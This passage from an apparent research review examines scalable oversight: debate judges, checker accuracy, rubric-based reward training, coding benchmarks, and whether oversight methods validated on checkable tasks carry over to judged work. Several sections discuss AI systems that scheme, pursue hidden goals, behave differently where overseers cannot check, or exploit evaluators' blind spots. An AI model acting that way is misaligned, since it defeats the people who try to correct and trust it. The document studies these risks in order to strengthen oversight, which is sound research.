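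Their comparison of checking methods shows much larger differences. The table gives average scores for pairs in which the checker was at least five points more accurate than the writer.

| What the second model does | MMLU | TriviaQA, no source text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether the answer is right | 52% | 53% | 60% |
| Reads the answer, and researchers measure its surprise | 75% | 76% | 62% |
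| Answers the question itself, and researchers compare the answers | 76% | 79% | 90% |

The same models can look almost useless or very good as checkers, depending on the method. Jain and colleagues' human fact-checkers also did better or worse depending on which part of the AI's output they saw. But the 90% on GSM8K is not evidence that checking is easier than producing, because the models checked answers by solving the problems themselves. An overseer could not use this method on problems too hard for it to solve.

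### Judges of debates

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose a simple model of how skill at oversight depends on general ability. Below some level of ability g₁, an overseer cannot do the task, and small improvements don't help. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its skill rises in a straight line. Above g₂, it already does as well as the task allows. If g is general ability,

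- skill = s₁ when g is below g₁
- skill = s₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- skill = s₂ when g is above g₂.

The slope α is the increase in skill for each extra point of general ability. Engels and colleagues measure both with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time. They measure general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

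In one study, two AI debaters defended opposite answers for three rounds, and a judge model that could not see the source text then decided which answer was correct. More capable models were better judges on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and PrOntoQA (logic puzzles). On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the judge's capability made little difference.

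More capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge on any of the four. This is encouraging, but it is also expected if the same model argues both sides, because its extra skill then helps the true answer as much as the false one. The result provides little evidence about a strong dishonest debater facing a weaker honest one.

The flat result on BoolQ is hard to interpret because the model has two flat parts. The judges may all have been too weak to learn anything from the debates, or even the weakest may have learned all there was to learn from them. Accuracy near 50% would suggest the first explanation, and accuracy near 100% the second. Each set also contained only 20 questions, so for a judge who is right 70% of the time, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 10 points. A different 20 questions might have produced a different trend.

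### Creative writing without a right answer

Short stories are close to the purely judged end of the range, yet models seem to have a generation–verification gap there too. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had small models write several stories for each prompt, compare them in pairs and select the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, used as the standard of quality, preferred the selected stories to ordinary ones. Its preference grew with the number of candidates and was stronger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

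The researchers then used a model's own judgements as a reward for training it. With a fixed rubric, or list of criteria, the reward rose steadily but the stories did not consistently improve. When they trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, scores on that criterion kept rising, but overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined.

Motwani and colleagues therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the weight in the reward. They also had the judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compare stories in pairs instead of scoring each separately. Three professional annotators preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each had independently chosen the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, all three would have agreed on only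 about 38%. In automatic comparisons, the method's win rate rose from 54.6% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75.2% for the largest.

The result again depended on how the stories were judged. When Claude 4.5 Opus compared stories in pairs, it chose the trained model's 59% of the time, but when it scored them separately, the trained model's stories had a slightly lower average (40.0 against 40.8).

Motwani and colleagues repeated the training on HealthBench, a test of health advice with detailed grading criteria. Replacing paired comparisons with separate scores cut the win rate for stories from 73.9% to 55.7%, but only reduced the improvement in health advice from 14.6% to 13.4%. They attribute the difference to the criteria. A judge can score a health answer alone because whether it lists every side effect is a fairly definite question, while it is easier to judge whether a story has a clear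 plot by comparing it with another. This suggests that verifiability affects which form of checking works best, although stories and health advice differ in many other ways.

### The findings side by side

| Task | Source of truth | Measure | Trend with scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Raters' opinions | Recognition minus critique, best of two | Positive at every size, no trend |
| 3-SAT | A program | Recognition minus critique, best of two | Positive, trend unclear |
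| Addition | A program | Recognition minus critique, best of two | Negative, trend unclear |
| RACE | An answer key | Recognition minus critique, best of two | Negative, but apparently rising |
| Small sudokus | A program | Gain from checking own solutions | Large for some models, apparently small for the smallest |
| Invented facts | The training text | Recognition compared with recall | Gap opens, then closes with training, sooner in larger models |
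| Competition proofs | Expert labels | Accuracy on correct and wrong steps | Weak checkers miss most errors, stronger ones catch more |
| TriviaQA | An answer key | Checker's surprise at wrong answers | Rises with the checker's lead over the writer |
| MMLU and GSM8K | An answer key | Checker's surprise at wrong answers | No detectable trend |
| TruthfulQA, QuALITY and PrOntoQA | An answer key | Judge's rating in debates | Rises with the judge's general ability |
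| BoolQ | An answer key | Judge's rating in debates | Almost flat |
| Short stories | AI and human preferences | Win rate of selected stories, and of stories after training | Rises with model size |

"Scale" means different things in different rows. For summaries and stories, a larger model is both a better writer and a better checker. In the debates, what varies is the judge's ability, and on TriviaQA it is the checker's lead over the writer. If a gap grows while both abilities improve together, that does not show that a fixed overseer could keep up with a system that is still improving.

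### What could explain the pattern

Verifiability alone does not explain the pattern. A program can check addition and 3-SAT equally well, but the gap between recognition and critique has opposite signs on the two. QuALITY and BoolQ both have answer keys, but judges clearly improved with ability only on QuALITY. Hard-to-verify work also does not always have smaller gaps, since the gap on short stories grew with model size.

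The evidence is strongest for training exposure, because *The Future of Facts* varied it directly and found that the gap opened and closed in response. The evidence on measurement is also strong, because researchers changed the form of the question or the method of checking while keeping the same models and problems. These changes moved scores by 10 points or more, as large as many of the differences between tasks.

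Difficulty must matter too, since the gain from selection depends on p, but none of these studies varied difficulty alone. Zhou and colleagues found that a more able checker helped much less on hard problems than on medium ones. This would be expected if the checkers had not yet reached the rising part of Engels and colleagues' curve. Answer format is hard to separate from difficulty. For example, MMLU offers four options and TriviaQA offers none, but they also test different knowledge.

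So far, verifiability has varied only between tasks that also differ in other ways, so these results do not show whether its effect is large or close to zero.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

Researchers could change how easy a claim is to verify without changing the claim. They would start with claims from research reports that they had already labeled true or false, with some effort. One group of checkers would see only the claim, another would also get short search extracts, a third would get the full documents, and a fourth could rerun the analysis. The claim, its writer and its reference label would be the same in every group, so any difference in accuracy would come from the evidence available to the checker.

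To compare different kinds of task, such as arithmetic, trivia, proofs and forecasts, they would also have to control the other possible causes:

- **Difficulty:** the writer should be right about half the time on each kind of task, so that p is the same.
- **Format:** checkers should always see one right and one wrong answer of similar length and choose between them. A smaller test with yes/no questions would show how much the format matters.
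- **Exposure:** half the questions should use material that appeared after every model's knowledge cutoff, or that the researchers invented.
- **Measure:** the main result should be q, the probability of choosing the right answer. A weaker model or a person should also choose after reading the checker's critiques, which would show how much of the checker's knowledge its explanations convey.

Experiments should vary the writer and the checker separately, and include checkers much weaker than the writer. Detecting a difference between a q of 70% and one of 80%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 290 pairs of answers per group. Testing whether better evidence helps a weak checker 10 percentage points more than a strong one takes about 580 pairs in each of four groups, or fewer if every group judges the same pairs.

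If verifiability is an important cause, q should rise as checkers get better evidence, and the differences between kinds of task should remain after matching. If the differences disappear once p is equal, difficulty was responsible. If they remain only on familiar material, the likely cause is exposure. Short stories could not be included in this comparison on equal terms, because p and q are undefined for tasks without a right answer.

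## Whether results carry over to work that can only be judged

Nobody can score a strategy memo the way they can score a forecast. Anyone who wants to use an oversight method on such work has to infer from its results on tasks with answers that it will succeed. This inference has three steps, each with its own assumption.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The method improves oversight on fully checkable tasks | Overseers in the test need help for the same reasons as overseers in real use |
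| Researchers correctly predict how well it will do on partially verifiable tasks | The reference labels are right, and nobody adjusted the method or the prediction after seeing them |
| Researchers therefore expect it to work on purely judged tasks | Whatever makes the method work does not depend on having an answer that someone can obtain |

Researchers can investigate the first two assumptions with better experiments and label audits, but they can't test the third directly because that would require the missing answers.

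The third assumption could fail if critiques help programmers mainly because programmers can test them, since success with code would then be poor evidence about work such as strategy memos. When a critique names an input that makes a program crash, a reader can run the program to check. If a critique says that a memo underestimates a competitor, the reader has no similar way to check it.

Results could also fail to carry over because the overseen system behaves differently when people can't check its work. Leike worries that an assistant may come to know better than its developers which tasks they can evaluate. It could then do careful work on those tasks and exploit the developers' ignorance on the rest, and tests on tasks with known answers would not reveal this.

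### Hidden answers and no single answer

Some tasks that can only be judged have a true answer that nobody can obtain. A company either would or wouldn't have earned more under a different strategy, and an AI system either is or isn't covertly pursuing its own goal. An overseer's verdict on such a question is still right or wrong, so it makes sense to ask whether a method's accuracy on checkable tasks carries over to these tasks.

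Other tasks have no single correct answer. Two editors can disagree about the ending of a novel without either being mistaken, so there is no accuracy to measure. For such tasks, a method can at most help people reach a judgement they would still hold after more thought and with more information. Leike wants machines to do the intellectual work of evaluation in these cases and people to concentrate on expressing their preferences, which is itself hard when the matter is complicated.

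Most real work combines parts that can be checked with parts that can only be judged. A memo that recommends entering the Brazilian market may include import duties that anyone can look up, a sales forecast, a claim about what would happen if the company stayed out, and a view of how much risk its owners should accept. Evidence from fact-checking and forecasting is relevant to the first two. It is relevant to the third only if the inference above holds, and hardly at all to the fourth.

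### The case for carry-over

Leike wants to train AI systems to do alignment research, which aims to make AI reliably do what people intend. He believes such research is easier to evaluate than to produce. If an AI assistant critiqued research proposals, people could rule out those with flaws they would recognise once shown them. Recursive reward modelling would extend this to flaws that take longer arguments to establish.

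He acknowledges the objection that a system rewarded for convincing proposals may produce ones that look good to people but are fundamentally broken. He answers that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too. They couldn't convince colleagues of a good idea, because each colleague would have to come up with it on their own, and science doesn't work that way.

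This is a good reason to think that people can evaluate some research. It is a weaker reason to think they can evaluate research that a system has optimised to win approval, since most scientists' ideas have not been optimised so intensely. Leike concedes that the principle has exceptions, such as encryption, where scrambling a message is much easier than breaking the code. He also doubts that people have a good way of telling which economic policies are sound.

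He also argues that an oversight method need not work on every judged task if it works well enough to find one good alignment technique, because that technique might then apply to tasks the method could never oversee. Mathematicians can likewise prove general facts about a class of problems without being able to solve every problem in it. If he is right, oversight has to succeed on fewer judged tasks, but people would still have to evaluate that technique correctly.

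Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects a different kind of carry-over. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that training on a broad range of tasks would produce skills that nobody had trained directly. He compares this to the history of text prediction. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text. Generalisation began with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide sample of the internet and could continue a list of house sizes and prices with rough but sensible estimates. Amodei sees reinforcement learning following the same path, from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

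Patel objected that someone who puts so much weight on verification can't really believe that the models generalise. Amodei replied that substantial generalisation from verifiable to unverifiable tasks was already happening. He gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel.

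Amodei's claim is about what models can do, so even if he is right, people may not be able to oversee the resulting work. A model trained on code could learn to write excellent strategy memos, and its overseers might still be unable to tell an excellent memo from a persuasive bad one. In that case greater skill would make oversight harder, because the bad memos would be more persuasive too.

### The case against

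Bowkis and colleagues doubt both kinds of carry-over. They are concerned with the safety assessment that would come at the end of a largely automated research programme. This assessment would estimate the probability that the next AI system is scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Producing it takes many "fuzzy" tasks, which are hard to supervise, lack clear criteria, and are subject to systematic flaws in human judgement.

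One response is to train on a proxy task that is easier to supervise and hope that the skill transfers. Suppose developers want a model that can design experiments to test whether another model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since many of those results are already known. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the model will learn to predict a flawed measure. To find out whether the training had worked, developers would have to judge the experiments the model designs, which is the task they couldn't supervise.

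Bowkis and colleagues answer Amodei's optimism by distinguishing fuzzy tasks from ones that are hard to supervise. Writing has no clear criteria, but it is easy to supervise because people can readily tell whether a text is good. They argue that direct training on human preferences, or on a model's own critiques, explains models' success at writing better than transfer from mathematics and code does. On their view, a model's ability to write well is therefore not evidence that it has good judgement about safety.

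The history of science also weakens Leike's point about communication. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. They easily explained the idea and persuaded each other of it, but it was wrong. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues fear that there would be no time to correct a mistaken safety assessment, because the first clear sign of the error could be harm done by a system already in use.

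Reviewers may also miss errors because AI systems make unfamiliar ones. An AI doing research might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test to the model being tested. A person is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer is unlikely to look for it. Less obvious clues could reveal the test in places that no reviewer would think to check.

### Correct findings that add up to a wrong conclusion

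Bowkis and colleagues' most distinctive objection is that the many pieces of evidence in a safety assessment can share a weakness, even if every finding is sound. For example, ten papers might all rest on the same theory of how models behave.

When papers rely on the same theory, the chance that it is wrong can greatly weaken their combined evidence. Suppose each paper gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if a model is not scheming and 30% of the time if it is. If the results are independent, ten reassuring papers favour "not scheming" by 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a scheming model would in that case look just as reassuring as one that is not scheming, the ten papers favour "not scheming" by only about 10 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should then put the probability of scheming at about 9%, rather than 0.002%,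 and a hundred more reassuring papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

Shared weaknesses can come from the AI systems that did the research, the biases of the people who reviewed it, or common methods. They are hard to list in advance. Three papers can depend on each other as a group even if no two are correlated. Reading only the few most important papers would simplify the calculation, but an AI system would probably have to choose them, and its choice would also need checking.

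Debate suits an argument in which each step follows from the last, because the honest side can win by showing the judge a single broken step. An overconfident safety assessment may not have one. Each paper it cites may be accurate about its own uncertainty, with the mistake lying in how the papers were combined, so debate may not expose the mistake. Splitting the assessment into smaller questions still leaves some that need judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful if people judge the parts better than the whole, but they consider how often that happens an open question.

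Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is one of the proposals that inspired the research plan they criticise. They also cite it for a possible solution, which is to understand generalisation well enough, through theory and experiment, to predict from a proxy how a model will do on the true task without evaluating that task directly. But before anyone relied on such a theory, it would need to be tested on tasks where its predictions could turn out wrong.

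Partially verifiable tasks can provide such tests, including for the problem of combined evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents predict sets of correlated events. For example, if several forecasts all depended on one election, an overseer who treated them as independent would be far too confident about the whole set, and this mistake would eventually become clear from the outcomes. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well a different agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read and fewer correlations to untangle, but a faithful summary would score well even if the original conclusions were wrong.

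### Code scored by tests and by people

The same code can be both tested and judged, so software offers direct evidence of how well success on a checkable standard predicts success on a judged one. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and found that none was ready to merge.

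That contrast is less stark than it looks, because only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. Even if half of all test-passing submissions were good enough to pass review, all four would fail one time in 16. The problems the reviewers found are more informative.

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
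| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was associated with working code, as it should be, but not clearly with anything else. With so few submissions, even a sizeable relationship could have gone unnoticed. The faults were also fairly quick to fix. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had taken to do the tasks.

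METR took the tasks from an earlier trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down by about 20%, and suggested that unmet standards of this kind might help explain the slowdown. The slowdown was measured in early 2025, and there is no reliable update. METR (2026) considers its newer trial an unreliable measure of the current effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI.

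The later study, in which project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, gives a firmer estimate. After METR corrected for the maintainers' tendency to reject good human work as well, the maintainers' approval rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Whether the gap is growing matters more for carry-over than its size, because a constant gap would be predictable. Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference was not significant at the 5% level. The difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, the gap appeared to be closing. Without the correction for strict maintainers, the difference was 15.5 points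 a year and clearly significant, so the conclusion depends partly on how one treats noise in human judgement.

The details suggest that test performance and code quality can improve at different times. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many submissions went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, but the share that maintainers approved barely changed. The step to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code by the maintainers' standards than Anthropic's models did. A forecast based only on test scores would have missed these differences in code quality and approval.

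### Turning maintainers' judgement into criteria

The coding company Cognition has tried to make the parts of code review that usually require judgment checkable. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers of open-source projects wrote down what would make them accept or refuse a change, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Programs check some of the criteria and a language model checks others. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

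In one task, a new function had to print every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest the old way. A user would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. The maintainer's criterion is in effect an experienced person's prediction of future trouble, and the change fails it because the lines would end up in different places if anyone later redirected the function's output.

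The writers of each task looked for gaps in the criteria by trying to score well with deliberately bad work and to fail with unusual but valid work. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI found many of that benchmark's tasks to be broken, so it is easy to improve on.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more essential criteria than the previous version. Many of them concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3 had the lowest, 17.7%, down from 44.2%.

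The eight models that Cognition lists for both versions rank similarly on each, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but their scores are 9 to 26 points lower on the newer version. Results on the older version would have predicted fairly well which models would do best on the newer one, but not how well any of them would do. The same could be true of an overseer's accuracy. Safety depends on the level of that accuracy rather than on how methods rank, because the better of two methods could still miss most of the serious errors.

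The drop doesn't isolate the effect of judgement, because the tasks and the criteria changed together. Maintainers also don't review each new submission, so a high score shows only that a change meets the criteria they wrote down, as the graders interpret them. To find out whether maintainers would merge the passing changes, someone would have to give them a sample without saying where the changes came from. METR's method, including its control group of human-written changes, would work for this.

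### Whether checkable rewards improve judged work

If Amodei is right, training on checkable rewards should also improve qualities that the rewards don't measure. An experiment described earlier gives a reason not to count on this. When Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for factual precision, its answers became more accurate, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers until the researchers added a judge's preference to the reward.

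That experiment used a small model and a narrow reward, whereas Amodei's prediction concerns large models and broad training. Still, it shows that a quality that has to be judged can decline while a checkable one improves. Motwani and colleagues (2026) had more success training models to write stories using a model's own judgements, but only by adding new criteria during training. METR regards the quality of such AI judges as an important open question. If they can give useful rewards for documentation or readability, the gap between what passes tests and what maintainers accept may be temporary.

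The same question arises for methods that choose among a model's answers. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* scores each answer by how uncertain the model is towards the end of it. This score did about as well as majority voting on mathematics, science questions and code, and improved the choice of engineering designs by 20% over single attempts. For complex medical answers, the paper used a different method, which steers the model with hints such as experts' grading criteria. The medical gains of up to 26.5% therefore don't show that the original score carries over to judged work.

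*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and the researchers expect it to keep growing. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

A single round of rejections shows a gap but can't show whether it is growing, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models. The results would be easier to interpret if the reviewers also judged human papers of known quality under the same conditions, as METR's maintainers did with human-written changes. The rejections are mildly encouraging for oversight because the experts could see that the work was poor. The danger comes later, when agents write papers that experts would accept whether or not the papers are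 correct.

A direct experiment would take two copies of a model and train only one of them further, on mathematics, code and other checkable tasks, with no reward for style or usefulness. People would then compare the two copies' memos, reviews and research plans without knowing which copy wrote which. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split would take about 780 comparisons, at the same power and significance level as before. Half the material should be finished research plans with known results, because otherwise the experiment would show only that the trained copy had become more convincing.

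### A test with the truth hidden

Most experiments on oversight measure how well a method did. The inference to judged work needs evidence that researchers can say beforehand how well it will do, on tasks they have not seen and with systems more capable than the ones they studied. A test of this could run as follows:

1. Fix the oversight method in every detail: who the overseers are, what help they get, how long they have and how they combine their verdicts.
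2. Measure its accuracy at several small capability gaps, on fully checkable tasks and one kind of partially verifiable task.
3. Publish a prediction of its accuracy at larger gaps, with a margin of error.
4. Run the method on questions whose answers neither the overseers nor the designers know.
5. Reveal the answers and score both the overseers and the prediction.
6. Repeat the test in a new domain without changing the method or refitting the formula.

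For the third step, suppose that overseers are right 90% of the time when the system they oversee is as capable as they are, and 80% of the time when it is 200 Elo points better. Their odds of being right have fallen from 9:1 to 4:1. If each further 200 points multiplies the odds by the same 4/9, the odds at a gap of 400 points will be 16:9, which is an accuracy of 64%. If accuracy instead falls by ten percentage points each time, it will be 70%. Both rules fit the existing data exactly, and telling them apart takes about 490 independent questions. At 600 points the first rule gives 44%, which is worse than guessing, and the second gives 60%. An error in the formula that seems minor in the tested range can therefore change whether the method appears worth using beyond it.

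People who design an oversight method should not know the answers to the test tasks, because they make many small choices that can favour their method. Jain and colleagues (2025), for instance, picked the confidence level at which people took over from the AI partly because it worked well on the sentences they were testing. Forecasts make this easy because nobody knows the answers yet. With completed research, someone outside the team would have to keep the answers from the designers.

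The overseen system should argue for a wrong answer in half of the cases, so that overseers can't score well by trusting it. It should also be unable to tell which questions will eventually be resolved, because otherwise the test could not detect the behaviour Leike fears. As a precaution, testers can mix in questions that will never be resolved and compare how the system argues on those and on the rest, though a capable system might hide any differences.

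The new domain should share the features of judged work that are most likely to cause trouble. For example, researchers who fitted their formula to factual reports and short-term forecasts could apply it to research claims that rest on several linked pieces of evidence. Overseers would then have to combine correlated findings, which they never have to do when checking isolated claims.

### Why failure would be more informative

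A method that works on judged tasks should nearly always work on partially verifiable ones too, since these tend to be easier to oversee. A method that works on partially verifiable tasks is less certain to work on judged ones. Suppose a method has a 95% chance of passing a test on partially verifiable tasks if it would work on judged tasks, and a 60% chance if it would not. Someone who starts at even odds that it would work on judged tasks should raise that probability to 61% after a pass and lower it to 11% after a failure.

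| | Works on judged tasks | Does not work on them | Probability that it works, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Chance of failing | 5% | 40% | 11% |

Further passes help if they come from domains with different weaknesses. Three independent passes would raise the probability to 80%. But if all three involved the same models, overseers and designers, one blind spot could produce every pass, and the probability might stay close to 61%.

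An oversight method can fail a test even if the method is sound. The labels may have been wrong, the overseers may have lacked basic knowledge of the subject, or there may have been too few questions. Some tasks that can only be judged are also easier to oversee than some checkable ones, as when people can recognise a well-written paragraph but can't follow a proof. Researchers should therefore look for the cause of a failure before abandoning a method. Until they find it, they have little basis for using the method where further failures would go unnoticed.

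How a method fails also matters. If its accuracy is lower than predicted but declines smoothly, a better prediction formula may be enough. If its accuracy collapses at a particular gap, or only when the evidence is correlated, researchers have found a limit they would expect to meet again in work that can only be judged. They could redesign the method and test it on fresh questions.

Success on partially verifiable tasks would justify using the method on tasks that can only be judged, provided that they have a correct answer, the capability gap is no larger than those tested, mistakes are tolerable, and people keep auditing the parts they can check. It would not by itself justify trusting a safety assessment of a much more capable system, where both the capability gap and the harm from an error lie outside the tested range. On questions such as how a novel should end or how much risk a company's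 owners should accept, even a perfect record would show only that the method gets the relevant facts and forecasts right.
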